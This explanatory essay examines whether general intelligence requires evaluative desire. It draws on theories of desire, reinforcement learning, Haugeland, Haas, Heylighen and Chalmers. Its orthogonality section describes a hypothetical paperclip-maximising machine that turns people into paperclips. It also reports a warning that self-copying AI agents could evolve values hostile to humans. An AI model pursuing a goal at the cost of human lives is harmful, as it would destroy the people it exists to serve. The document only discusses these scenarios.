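# Does General Intelligence Require Evaluative Desire?

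## What the question means

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all ask whether general intelligence requires evaluative desire. The question is whether something could understand and solve problems of every kind while caring about nothing. Humans are the one agreed example of general intelligence, and they care about many things. They get hungry and bored, prefer winning to losing, and drop a line of thought when it stops seeming worth the trouble. Perhaps nobody could think well without caring about things in this way, or perhaps it only reflects the kind of animal in which thinking happened to evolve.

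Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, have sharpened the disagreement because they do much of what people call thinking, yet it is hard to point to anything they want. Richard Sutton is a computer scientist and a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and reward. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" and denied that language models have one. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, all at the University of California San Diego, took nearly the opposite view. Johnson reports for the university that they argued in *Nature* that language models already have general intelligence, and that their growing autonomy adds nothing to it.

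Some of the disagreement is about what words mean, so this section defines three terms. Evaluation means ranking states, options or outcomes as better or worse, with or without feeling. A satellite navigator evaluates routes when it sorts them by travel time. Evaluative desire is narrower. It is a state of a system that presents an outcome as good or bad by the system's own standard and guides its attention, learning or action accordingly. The navigator probably lacks evaluative desire, because the driver chose the destination and the programmers chose travel time as the standard. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains.

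### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who thinks intelligence requires evaluation may hold any of four views, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The definition claim is that evaluation is part of what "intelligence" means, much as being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means. Suppose engineers build a system by copying expert knowledge into it, and it answers any question anyone asks without ever ranking one outcome above another. If English speakers reserve "intelligent" for things with some stake in how matters turn out, this system is not intelligent. It goes on answering the questions all the same. The argument about the word would be over, and nobody would have learned anything about what machines can do. (Read to the letter, this claim would drag the next one along with it, because nothing could then earn the name without evaluation. The other claims are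 only worth discussing if "general intelligence" means the bare ability.)

The acquisition claim is that a system cannot become generally intelligent without evaluation. Suppose a program learns by trial and error from a score after each attempt, and no other method of learning works on hard problems. Once it has learned, the engineers delete the scoring machinery and keep a fixed network that turns each problem directly into an answer. The system needed evaluation to become intelligent but no longer uses it. The example is less plausible if the finished system must also keep learning, because that learning would have to happen without evaluation too.

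The use claim is that, without evaluation, a system cannot use the intelligence it already has. The navigator illustrates this better than it illustrated desire. Surveyors can compile its map without ranking any place above another, but it cannot produce a route until somebody enters a destination, which amounts to ranking arrival there above arrival elsewhere. Because that ranking can come from someone else, the use claim can be true of evaluation and false of evaluative desire.

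The biological claim is that real evaluation must come from the needs of a living, self-maintaining body. This alone doesn't limit how intelligent a machine can be. If intelligence needs no evaluation, machines could outthink living things even if only living things care about anything. But if the acquisition claim is also true, no computer without something like a metabolism can acquire general intelligence, and if the use claim is also true, no such computer can exercise it. Each of these arguments has two premises, and rejecting either one is enough to avoid the conclusion.

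### Where goals enter the definitions

The definition claim is the easiest to examine, because the definitions are in print. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers dozens of them, and most of those from AI researchers refer to goals. The best known comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and also turned this definition into a mathematical measure. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that an agent must have an objective to succeed at, and that without one its intelligence "would have no observable consequences". This is a good reason to include goals in a test of intelligence, but a weaker reason to include them in the definition, because an agent can have an ability that it never shows. The remark therefore supports the use claim better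 than the definition claim.

Other definitions leave goals out. Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources, a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) discusses alongside Legg and Hutter's. This may still involve a goal, because a system that adapts has to change for the better by some measure. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require a machine to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They split this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, following a classification that psychologists derived from a century of intelligence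 tests.

Nothing on that list of ten is a goal of the system's own. The tests do include aims, but the examiner supplies them. The planning items require a sequence of actions that reaches a specified goal. In the adaptation items, the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its performance. It could treat each verdict as evidence about the rule, and find the rule without any preference for being right, even though "correct" is better than "incorrect". Much of the wider dispute involves this same possibility, that a signal that looks like praise or blame to an observer may work inside the system as plain information.

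Sutton openly holds the definition claim. In the interview he endorses the view of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He calls something without goals just "a behaving system". Patel suggested that language models have the goal of predicting the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Sutton replied that a goal has to be about changing the world, and predicting tokens doesn't change them. Patel then raised models trained by reward to solve Olympiad mathematics. Sutton said that mathematics was different from learning about the physical world, but he allowed that such models "can have a goal to find the proof" and that their trainers in some way give it to them. This concedes a lot, because if a goal given from outside counts, nearly any system that a person sets to work meets the requirement.

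Readers on the forum LessWrong made the same point in comments on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*. One remarked that the goals in McCarthy's definition need not belong to the intelligent agent, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. Another objected that bacteria have goals, such as finding food, but no intelligence. The bacteria example shows only that goals are not enough for intelligence, which Sutton could accept. The servant example is a stronger objection because a servant can work toward a goal without having a stake in it. But human servants have stakes of their own, such as wages, so the example illustrates the distinction well but is weaker evidence that a mind could work toward goals with no stakes at all.

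Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that evidence cannot settle which definition of artificial general intelligence is right, because rival definitions measure different things and build in different judgements about what matters. One of the paper's criteria for a usable definition is that it state whether autonomous goal-setting is required, excluded or a matter of degree. The popular definition, on which a machine qualifies once it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, scores low on this criterion because it leaves open whether performance on request is enough. Economic definitions, which require the machine to be able to do most paid work, score slightly better because replacing a worker presupposes some autonomy, even if the definition doesn't say so.

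Whether general intelligence includes evaluative desire by definition is largely a matter of how we choose to define the term. Whether a system needs such desire to acquire or use competencies is an open question that choosing a definition doesn't settle. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) treats general intelligence as the capacity to "acquire and deploy competencies" in any domain, which covers both acquisition and use. The paper lists twenty-three candidate requirements, including "emotion and valuation" and "intrinsic goal formation", but leaves those two undecided. Machines without inner motives might lack something essential, or they might just have a different design with different strengths.

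### Three accounts of desire

"Desire" is as contested as "intelligence". In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) distinguishes three main views among philosophers who want a theory of desire that fits natural science. Some hold that a desire essentially leads to action, others that it involves pleasure, and others that it lets a creature learn from rewards. An older tradition ties desire to goodness. The pleasure account raises questions about feeling that are best kept separate. The other three accounts can all be tried out on a chess program.

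Two kinds of chess program serve as examples. One searches several moves ahead and scores each resulting position with a formula its programmers wrote, which assigns points for features such as a queen or a sheltered king. The other starts without a formula and plays against itself many times, receiving a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Most philosophers since Hume have taken desire to be a state that moves its owner to act. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) calls this the main dogma about desire, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes its versions. In the simplest, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, and she does not desire to. The usual repair adds belief, so that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one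 believes likely to bring it about. A chess program with a bug that makes it throw away its queen every twentieth move would desire to lose queens on the simple version, but not on the repaired one, because its calculations do not select those moves as a means of losing a queen. With or without the bug, the program will find a different route to checkmate if the position changes, so on the repaired version it desires to win, provided that an internal model of the board counts as belief.

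A disposition to act may not be enough for desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He doesn't enjoy it, isn't doing it to hear music, and sees nothing good about it. Lauria and Deonna use the case to introduce the evaluative account, according to which the man has no desire to turn on radios because he doesn't evaluate doing so positively.

Believing that a thing is good seems too demanding a condition for desiring it. Shaw (2021), in *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*, describes Tom, who is looking at a dry sponge cake with a lavish chocolate coating when a scientist alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom now believes that the coating, the cake's one attraction, counts against eating it, but he still feels drawn to the cake. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, points out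 that a toddler desires many things, probably without having the concept "good". Defenders of the evaluative account mostly reply that a desired thing can seem good to someone who doesn't believe it is, as a stick in water seems bent to someone who knows it is straight. Hawkins thinks even this requires too much of the toddler if seeming good still calls for the concept, and she looks for a more primitive kind of evaluative content.

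Whether the chess programs have evaluative desires depends on how primitive that content can be. Each program explicitly ranks positions by giving them scores, and it plays toward the higher scores. If desire requires a concept of the good, or an experience of something as attractive, neither program has any, but if an internal mark that sorts options into better and worse is enough, both do, although in the first program the programmers' formula fixes what counts as better. We can also imagine a program with no scores, only a gigantic table that lists a winning move for every position. It would be the chess equivalent of the radio man, because it would win without anything inside it marking winning as good.

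Schroeder bases his own account on neuroscience. The action, pleasure and pull on attention that go with desire have a common cause in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. In his view, that system's output is a form of unconscious learning, so to desire something is to "use representations of p to drive reward-based learning", where p is the thing desired. The effects on action and feeling only normally accompany desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the odd consequence that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them or doing anything to bring them about.

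Schroeder's theory distinguishes two chess programs that the other accounts treat alike. The hand-scored program learns nothing from its games, so it has no desires. The self-taught program plausibly desires to win while it is learning, because its representation of a win drives the changes in its network. If the engineers switch learning off, the program plays the same moves, but the desire presumably lapses because the representation no longer drives any learning. Someone who accepts Schroeder's theory could therefore believe that a system needs desire to acquire intelligence but not to use it, while someone who prefers the action account could believe the reverse.

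The definition of evaluative desire above borrows from each of these. The mention of attention comes from T. M. Scanlon, who holds that when a person desires something, the thought of it keeps returning to them in a favourable light.

### Evaluation without feeling

"Caring about nothing" can mean ranking nothing as better or worse, or having no feelings about anything. The second meaning concerns valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Anything with valence is conscious by definition, because pleasantness and unpleasantness must be felt. Consciousness does not obviously require valence, since a person can see a grey wall without liking or disliking it. Evaluation means ranking things as better or worse, and its definition requires neither valence nor consciousness.

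Pleasure theorists of desire would object to separating these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson holds that desiring anything requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states closest to desire. He imagines beings that can feel but cannot act and are not even disposed to, and he finds it natural to say that they desire whatever would please them. If he is right, a chess program has no desires unless it has experiences. It would still have evaluations, though, and the four claims are about evaluation. To show that intelligence needs feeling, a pleasure theorist would also have to argue that intelligence could not work with unfelt rankings alone.

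Some evidence suggests that ranking and feeling can occur separately in animals. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson in which rats without a working dopamine reward system could apparently still enjoy tastes. It also cites a review by Berridge on drugs that cause pleasure without acting through that system. These results are evidence that pleasure is not the same thing as activity in the reward system. They do not show that the learning happens without any feeling in a healthy animal, since that activity may well be a normal cause of pleasure.

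Haas (2023) argues in *The Evaluative Mind* that minds constantly assess states of affairs as better or worse. She describes this valuation as "subpersonal", meaning that it is a mechanism in a person that the person need not notice, like the adjustment of the pupils to light. One of her examples is binocular rivalry. When experimenters show a different picture to each eye, people see the two alternately, and they tend to see a picture first or for longer if it has come with a reward. The pictures are ranked before the conscious experience begins, so people don't decide which one they see.

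### Reward, value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning defines "better" and "worse" precisely. An agent moves among states of its environment, and at each step it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the latest outcome was. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, given how the agent behaves, with distant rewards usually counting for less. Haas illustrates the difference with coffee. Grinding the beans is not rewarding, but it has value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is rewarding.

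A learner doesn't know the values at the start and has to estimate them. One common method, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate for a state as soon as the next state comes into view, without waiting for the end of the journey. Haas borrows an illustration from Sutton. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain for Saturday on Monday, and only 60% on Tuesday, can already lower the Monday forecast for similar weeks to come. In symbols:

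V(s) := V(s) + a[r + gV(s') − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of state s, which the agent is leaving, s' is the state it reaches, and r is the reward it receives on the way. The number g, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the value the agent expected and the value it then found. The learning rate a sets how much of that gap each update corrects.

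In another example adapted from Haas, an agent walks from A to B and from B to a door. Reaching the door brings a reward of 1 and ends the walk, and nothing else brings any reward. Suppose a = 0.5, g = 0.9, and every value starts at 0. On the first walk, the step from A to B changes nothing, because both values are 0. The step to the door produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and B's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second walk, B already has value when the agent steps there from A. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so A's value rises to 0.225.

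| Walk | Error on reaching B | New value of A | Error on reaching the door | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many walks | near 0 | near 0.9 | near 0 | near 1 |

Worth has spread backwards from the door to places that never gave any reward. The errors have shrunk towards zero, and learning stops when they reach it, even though the reward at the door is as large as before.

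The source of the reward is a separate question, and a sensitive one in this debate. In machine learning, a researcher chooses the reward to specify what the machine should achieve. Animals have to produce it internally. The taste of an apple reaches the brain as one more sensation, and something inside the animal has to turn it into a reward. Haas mentions two possible explanations but commits to neither. Inherited mechanisms may convert sensations into pleasure signals, or people may set themselves goals and measure how far they are from reaching them. A learner whose reward comes from outside certainly evaluates, but evaluative desire requires it to evaluate by its "own standard". Whether it does depends on whether training can make a standard the system's own.

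### How engineers train a language model

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, which involve evaluation in different ways. In pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of human text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that score highly. Engineers also train models on problems with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. An automatic checker rewards the model's successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to use the methods that led to them.

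Pretraining is a hard case because it uses a score, which measures how improbable the network made the true next token, and adjusts the network to lower it. This score ranks versions of the network by their accuracy, not the things the text describes, so a sentence about a rescue is scored in the same way as a sentence about a drowning. If every such score counted as evaluation, the acquisition claim would be true of any machine that learns from its errors, which would leave little to dispute. The claim is worth testing only if evaluation means ranking outcomes or options by their worth, beyond how well the system predicted them.

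## Philosophical arguments that thinking needs evaluation

### Whether a reader has to care

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland published an essay on why computers were so bad at reading. "The trouble with artificial intelligence," he wrote, "is that computers don't give a damn." *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) treats this line as central to the essay. The line is still discussed, though the programs that prompted it are gone. Those programs applied explicit rules to stored facts, and they often failed to understand sentences that children understand.

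Haugeland chose reading as a test of intelligence because nobody can understand a text without understanding its topic, so a machine that could read anything would have to understand nearly everything. According to *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, to pass, a machine had to be able to use a text to answer any question that competent people could answer from it.

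Much of what a reader needs is common sense. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", the grammar allows either the coat or the bathtub to be wet, and the reader decides by knowing what people do with wet coats. Other texts require a grasp of the whole situation. In one of Haugeland's examples, a man called Khoja sees the moon reflected in a well and tries to rescue it with a hook on a rope. The hook snags on a rock, and when he pulls it free he lands on his back, proud to see the moon in the sky again. The reader has to work out that Khoja is mistaken, because this is never stated in the story.

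Haugeland also thought that understanding some stories requires the reader to care. In his example, a dog frightened a friend's pet rat, which ran so far up inside her jeans that she had to take them down in public to get it out. She did so "very sheepishly". German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness, and a translator who doesn't see that the scene is embarrassing won't know which to choose. Haugeland argued that nobody can be embarrassed without a sense of self that matters to them and that events can damage. He concluded that a computer can't understand the story because it has no such sense.

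The weak point is the assumption that understanding an emotion requires being able to have it. Even if only a creature with some dignity to lose can be embarrassed, one without it might still know what embarrassment is, what causes it and how people behave when they feel it. A historian can explain why a duellist felt bound to fight without sharing his code of honour, although Haugeland could reply that the historian draws on her own sense of honour. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?*, a response to Haugeland's 1985 book on AI, argues that he had not shown that understanding people's stake in themselves requires simulating the processes behind it. The paper adds that even if such simulation is necessary, a system could simulate a stake in itself without having one.

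Language models have since challenged the argument more than its critics did. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT resolves the raincoat sentence correctly and explains why. Researchers including Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who had long pressed the problem of common sense in AI, now concede that language models have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning. Lemelin accepts that today's models appear to meet all of Haugeland's conditions except caring. A system that can handle the raincoat sentence and detective stories would probably also pick the right German word for "sheepish".

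Lemelin still sides with Haugeland. On this reading, which draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, caring is a way of existing, as someone with a past they didn't choose and a future that concerns them, rather than a component to add to a machine that can nearly read. A machine that doesn't care, on this view, isn't reading at all, however good its answers. This keeps Haugeland's conclusion but changes what kind of claim it is. In 1979 Haugeland used the absence of caring to explain why machines failed a test. That explanation would have supported the use claim for evaluative desire, not just for evaluation. If machines can pass the test without caring, "understanding" now means something beyond the ability to pass it, and the argument supports only the definition claim.

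Haugeland later made a better argument, tying caring to truth, when he spoke to Pagondiotis in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A thought can be about something only if it can be wrong about it, and whether it is wrong has to depend on the thing itself. Scientists put their theories at risk in this way, because a theory rules out some experimental results. When one of those results occurs anyway, scientists are committed to resolving the conflict. Haugeland said that someone who "didn't give a damn about such internal conflicts" could not be a scientist. Sometimes the conflict persists for years, and scientists then have to face giving up the whole theory.

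If this is right, it supports the acquisition claim, because anything that learns about the world has to treat a clash between belief and observation as something to get rid of. That is hard to deny, but a network in pretraining already does it without ranking any outcome as better or worse than another. Haugeland also required the ability to take responsibility for what one values and to decide who one is. He was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of this, but he didn't explain why learning physics should require it. A physicist who has spent thirty years on a theory may need courage to abandon it, but a system with no career at stake wouldn't.

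### Valuation as a way of selecting

Haas quotes Haugeland's complaint and thinks it "basically right", but asks what giving a damn consists of. On her more modest account, a mind cares in the sense that it assesses how things are going relative to some goal, such as survival or a cup of coffee. She calls this process valuation and defines it as the subpersonal attribution of reward and value to things inside and outside the mind. These attributions depend on goals and circumstances, since coffee is worth having in the morning and worth avoiding at bedtime, and they also vary between people. A mind can attach them to objects, actions, and its own experiences and moods.

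Haas then argues that the function of valuation is to solve what she calls the selection problem. A mind can't do everything at once, so it constantly has to settle what to look at, remember, work out and do. On her account, it selects among the alternatives according to the reward and value it has attributed to them. It can also revise a value before trying anything. A newcomer to London who hears that Holborn station is under renovation will at once place less value on a route through Holborn. Valuation doesn't have to happen at the moment of choice, because values that the mind attributed long ago can still determine what it selects now. A system could therefore evaluate only while it learns and afterwards select by what it learned, which would fit the acquisition claim better than the use claim.

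Haas defends what she calls the weaker thesis, that minds evaluate as well as think, everywhere and at a basic level. She relies mostly on laboratory evidence that reward influences capacities from perception to planning. She compares the thesis to the claim that lots of swans are white. Each confirming case makes the thesis more probable, and enough cases of selection without valuation would refute it.

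The stronger thesis holds that the mind is fundamentally evaluative, and Haas divides it into two commitments. The scope commitment is that valuation guides all selection in the mind. The priority commitment is that evaluation comes before thinking, so people have their beliefs and memories because of what they assessed as better or worse. On this view, memory exists to keep what may be useful later rather than to record events as they happened. That would explain why people sometimes report extraordinarily detailed memories of a traumatic event. The mind can't yet tell which details will matter for future action, so it keeps them all.

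She accepts neither commitment. She says the scope commitment is too easily falsified, because a single exception would refute it and no amount of evidence could establish it. This is a strange objection, since scientists usually count it in a theory's favour that one clear counterexample would refute it. Her better reason is that the commitment is probably false, because evolution is messy and leaves by-products, so some mental capacities probably don't rely on valuation in any interesting way.

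The priority commitment has the opposite problem. An ingenious theorist can describe any thought or action as serving some reward, so no evidence could count against the commitment. If someone remembers a useless detail, the theorist can reply that it might have been useful. Haas also doubts that a theory explains much when it reduces everything in the mind to one thing. Calling the commitment untestable may be a little harsh, because a theorist who specified what counts as rewarding in advance, rather than afterwards, could predict which details people will remember.

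The weaker thesis is about minds like ours. Without valuation, Haas writes, such a mind "would not be the mind it is", but a different kind of mind might do without. Her thesis therefore gives the use claim some support, all of it from one family of examples, and it leaves the meaning of "intelligence" alone. The priority commitment would do more. If beliefs depended on earlier evaluations in every possible mind, the acquisition claim would follow, but Haas doesn't defend the commitment even for humans. (She compares her view with the hypothesis that maximising reward is enough for intelligence, but being enough is different from being necessary.)

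### The relevance argument

A more ambitious argument tries to show that any intelligence must evaluate. It starts from the frame problem, the problem of finding what is relevant without examining everything that might be. Pagondiotis takes an old example from Haugeland, "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so the pen must be a playpen. A program could also store the sizes of boxes and pens, but it would have to work out that it should look up size rather than colour or price. If it tries combinations of facts until one settles the matter, the number of combinations explodes. The previous sentence can also change the answer. If it was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be small enough to fit inside a fountain pen.

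People manage this without noticing. Lemelin quotes Davis and Marcus's example of a cook who has run out of lettuce and doesn't spend time considering whether to cut up a shirt for the salad.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) quantifies the difficulty. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. Finding the best move by examining every possible game would mean going through 30⁶⁰ sequences, about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Chess is an easy case because its rules limit what can happen next, while situations outside games have no such limits. The argument runs as follows in numbered steps.

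1. In any realistic situation, there are too many facts and courses of action that might matter for a physical system to examine them all.
2. An intelligent system nevertheless responds sensibly and in time.
3. So it leaves most of the possibilities unexamined.
4. It cannot decide what to leave out by inspecting each possibility, because that would mean examining them all.
5. So something must rank the possibilities by how much they matter before the system examines them.
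6. To rank possibilities by how much they matter is to evaluate them.
7. So an intelligent system needs evaluation.

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to fault. They also rule out the imaginary chess program that plays from a gigantic table, because no computer could hold such a table. Step 5 is less secure, since a system can narrow the field without ranking anything. A library catalogue, for example, directs a reader to the right shelf without scoring the other books. But the catalogue only helps with the kinds of question that the people who arranged the library had in mind. A general intelligence has to handle questions that nobody anticipated, so it seems to need some sort of ranking.

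Step 6 relies on an ambiguity in "matter". The size of a fountain pen matters to the meaning of the sentence because knowing it should change how a reader interprets the sentence, not because the size is good or bad. A detective's assistant who doesn't care whether anyone catches the murderer can still see that the muddy boots are relevant to the case and the curtains aren't. Ranking facts by their relevance to a question is different from ranking outcomes as better or worse. When time is short, the system does have to evaluate, because it must weigh getting a better answer against getting one sooner, but the designers could do that weighing beforehand by setting a time limit.

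Heylighen's own account of language models makes the difficulty worse. He says they avoid the combinatorial explosion by going straight to the most plausible continuations of a text. The network has learned from human writing what usually follows in similar contexts, and it gives more weight to the earlier words that help most in predicting the next one. If he is right, these models find what is relevant without evaluation, by ranking continuations by probability.

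Heylighen would disagree, because he thinks the probabilities reflect the values of the people who wrote the texts. People don't want to eat shirts, so recipes don't call for chopped shirts. This is true, but the cooks did the evaluating. A network that has learned from them might not rank any meal above another, just as a network trained to imitate grandmasters could play good chess by estimating which move a grandmaster would probably make. Heylighen's point therefore supports only a weaker version of the acquisition claim, in which someone must have done the evaluating before the system could learn what is relevant, but not necessarily the system itself.

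Even if step 6 holds, the argument doesn't show that general intelligence requires evaluative desire. Relevance presupposes a purpose, but the purpose can be someone else's. The hand-scored chess program, for example, handles 30⁶⁰ games by searching only a few moves ahead, and it evaluates by its programmers' standard.

Someone who thinks general intelligence requires desire might reply that programmers can't foresee every situation, so the system would have to extend the standards they gave it to new cases by itself. This seems right, and it is probably the best argument that selection requires desire. But it shows only that the system must set and rank its own new subgoals, which it could do to serve an ultimate goal that came from outside.

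Heylighen concludes that "intelligence cannot exist without some in-built valuation mechanism", but he doesn't go on to claim that it requires desire either. He calls language models intelligent even though he thinks they have "acquired preferences" and lack "inherent values", which he thinks come from an organism's drive to maintain itself. If his argument works, it supports the use claim for evaluation but not for desire. The same is true of the acquisition claim, to the extent that a learner must select what to learn from.

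### Whether any intelligence can have any goal

Heylighen also uses the relevance argument against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up converting everything, including people, into paperclips. If the thesis is true, making a machine more intelligent doesn't ensure that it will have sensible goals.

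Heylighen objects that the thesis separates intelligence from values, although the two evolved and work together in living things. A berry's bitter taste is both a judgment that the berry is bad and a prediction that it will make the animal ill. A machine with one rigid goal, he argues, would lack the many values it needs to decide what to ignore. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would never finish listing hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, finding a strategy against each, and checking how the strategies interact. Replacing wood with metal to keep out termites, for example, invites rust. In his view, a language model asked to design a paperclip factory avoids this problem, and it would never suggest people as raw material because nothing it learned makes that a plausible next step.

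This proves less than Heylighen thinks. A machine with the goal of curing every disease couldn't list all the obstacles either. The frame problem is the same whatever the goal, and learned rules of thumb are the way around it in each case. In one variant of chess, players win by giving away all their pieces. The self-taught chess program could learn that game by the same method as ordinary chess, and it would come to pick out chances to lose its queen instead of threats to it. A paperclip machine could likewise learn that termites matter and most birds don't. It could also get a long way without removing every conceivable obstacle, just as people build factories without a complete list of what might go wrong.

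The thesis doesn't require intelligence and values to be separate parts of a mind. One chemist may make medicines and another may make poisons. Each will have learned what was useful for her own purposes and will notice things in the laboratory that the other misses, so knowledge and values are thoroughly mixed in both. The two chemists can still be equally skilled despite their different goals.

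Heylighen concedes much of this. He warns that if people selected AI agents for their ability to copy themselves, the agents could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and that their intelligence would make them dangerous. Such agents would be intelligent and have goals unlike ours, which is what Bostrom says is possible. Heylighen reasonably argues that a model trained on human text will start out with something close to common human standards. But Bostrom's thesis is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

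The orthogonality thesis has a few unusual exceptions. For example, a machine whose final goal was to be as unintelligent as possible would not stay intelligent for long if it succeeded. The thesis is still compatible with the idea that intelligence needs evaluation, because a mind could need a goal even if almost any goal would do. Every agent Bostrom describes has a final goal and ranks outcomes by it.

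### What prediction leaves out

A forecast of rain on Saturday isn't enough to decide whether to move a picnic indoors. The decision also depends on whether people would rather stay dry, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't supply that preference. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that to act towards a goal, a system has to know its present state and the state it is aiming for, and has to order what it perceives as good or bad relative to the goal. A purely predictive model has learned which symbols tend to occur together, but it has no such ordering.

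The ordering therefore has to come from somewhere else. Ma and Narayanan think it comes from grounding, by which they mean a consistent connection between symbols and the outside things they stand for. They think learning from experience also comes from grounding, and that it requires being able to tell good states from bad ones and move towards the good ones.

Ma and Narayanan are right that predictions alone do not select an action. But a predictor can rank actions by predicting the choices of someone who has preferences. If asked what a person who wanted dry sandwiches would do on a wet Saturday, a language model can answer that the person would eat indoors. The question supplies the preference as a fact about the person. If the model is connected to a calendar and carries out its own answer, it moves the picnic indoors. Something had to supply the goal, as Ma and Narayanan say, but the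 model may not need separate machinery for valuing things.

Their argument also depends on how they define intelligence. They collect five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and identify four traits: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that anything with all four is intelligent by every one of these definitions. That would make the four traits together sufficient for intelligence, but it wouldn't make each of them necessary.

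Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. This is clearly true of Legg and Hutter's, which mentions goals. It is less clear for the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's, which lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and solving problems, so they have to assert that planning and problem solving are themselves directed at goals. The argument therefore supports the definition claim only for people who already include goals in the definition. It better supports the use claim, because a system needs an ordering from somewhere to do anything with its predictions.

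They do not think the system must care. "An uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent," they write, provided it achieves its goals effectively. They count emotion, consciousness and setting new goals for oneself as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence as such. This is consistent with their demand for motivation, because by "motivation" they mean an ordering of states and a directive to move toward higher-ranked ones, wherever the ordering and directive come from.

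They illustrate this with an imaginary language model that has tools, a memory and internet access. A cooperative human tells it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes and small programs, compare the average return on each, and shift its effort to whatever pays best. Such an agent would evaluate constantly, although only the human wants the money. If that is possible, the use claim holds for evaluation but not for evaluative desire. If ranking options by someone else's goal counts as real evaluation, the biological claim would also be false, because the agent has no living body.

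### A thinker without feelings

The philosopher David Chalmers has imagined conscious creatures that perceive and reason but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. Chalmers uses them to ask whether a creature without feelings would matter morally, and whether it would be wrong to kill one. They also seem to be a counterexample to the idea that thinking requires caring, since a Vulcan physicist could apparently prove theorems and design experiments even if nothing ever felt good or bad to her.

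The usual reply to the Vulcan example is that a Vulcan lacks feeling but still evaluates. Chalmers's Vulcans can have goals, such as advancing science, but take no pleasure in achieving them. A Vulcan physicist abandons a fruitless calculation and prefers the shorter of two proofs, so something in her ranks options as better or worse. She is therefore a counterexample only to the claim that intelligence needs valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of feeling. Bakshi treats "emotion and valuation", the role of feeling in generating preferences, as a single candidate requirement, but the Vulcan example is a reason to separate the two.

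The Vulcan has no desires on the pleasure account, but on the action account she desires to advance science. She also complicates Haugeland's view, because she could value her reputation and act to protect it without ever feeling embarrassed. She could probably still work out that the woman with the rat was embarrassed and choose the right German word. "Giving a damn" would then mean either having a stake in what happens or feeling that one has a stake, and reading might require at most the first.

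A counterexample to the use claim would also have to lack evaluation. A Vulcan might know all of physics but have no preferences, not even for a true answer over a false one or for finishing over stopping. Left alone, she would have no reason to pursue one thought rather than another. Her thoughts might still follow each other by association, as in a daydream, but she would solve a problem only by luck.

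If she is also disposed to answer any question she is asked, she becomes useful again. But on a hard question she has to try some approaches before others, and to do this well she must rank them by how likely they are to lead to an answer. Reaching an answer is now her goal, at least in the thin sense in which a satellite navigator has one. Like Quinn's man who turns on every radio he comes across, she sees nothing good in what she does. Anyone who thinks he has no desire to turn on radios should also say that she has no desire to answer. On that view, she is a general intelligence that evaluates without desiring anything.

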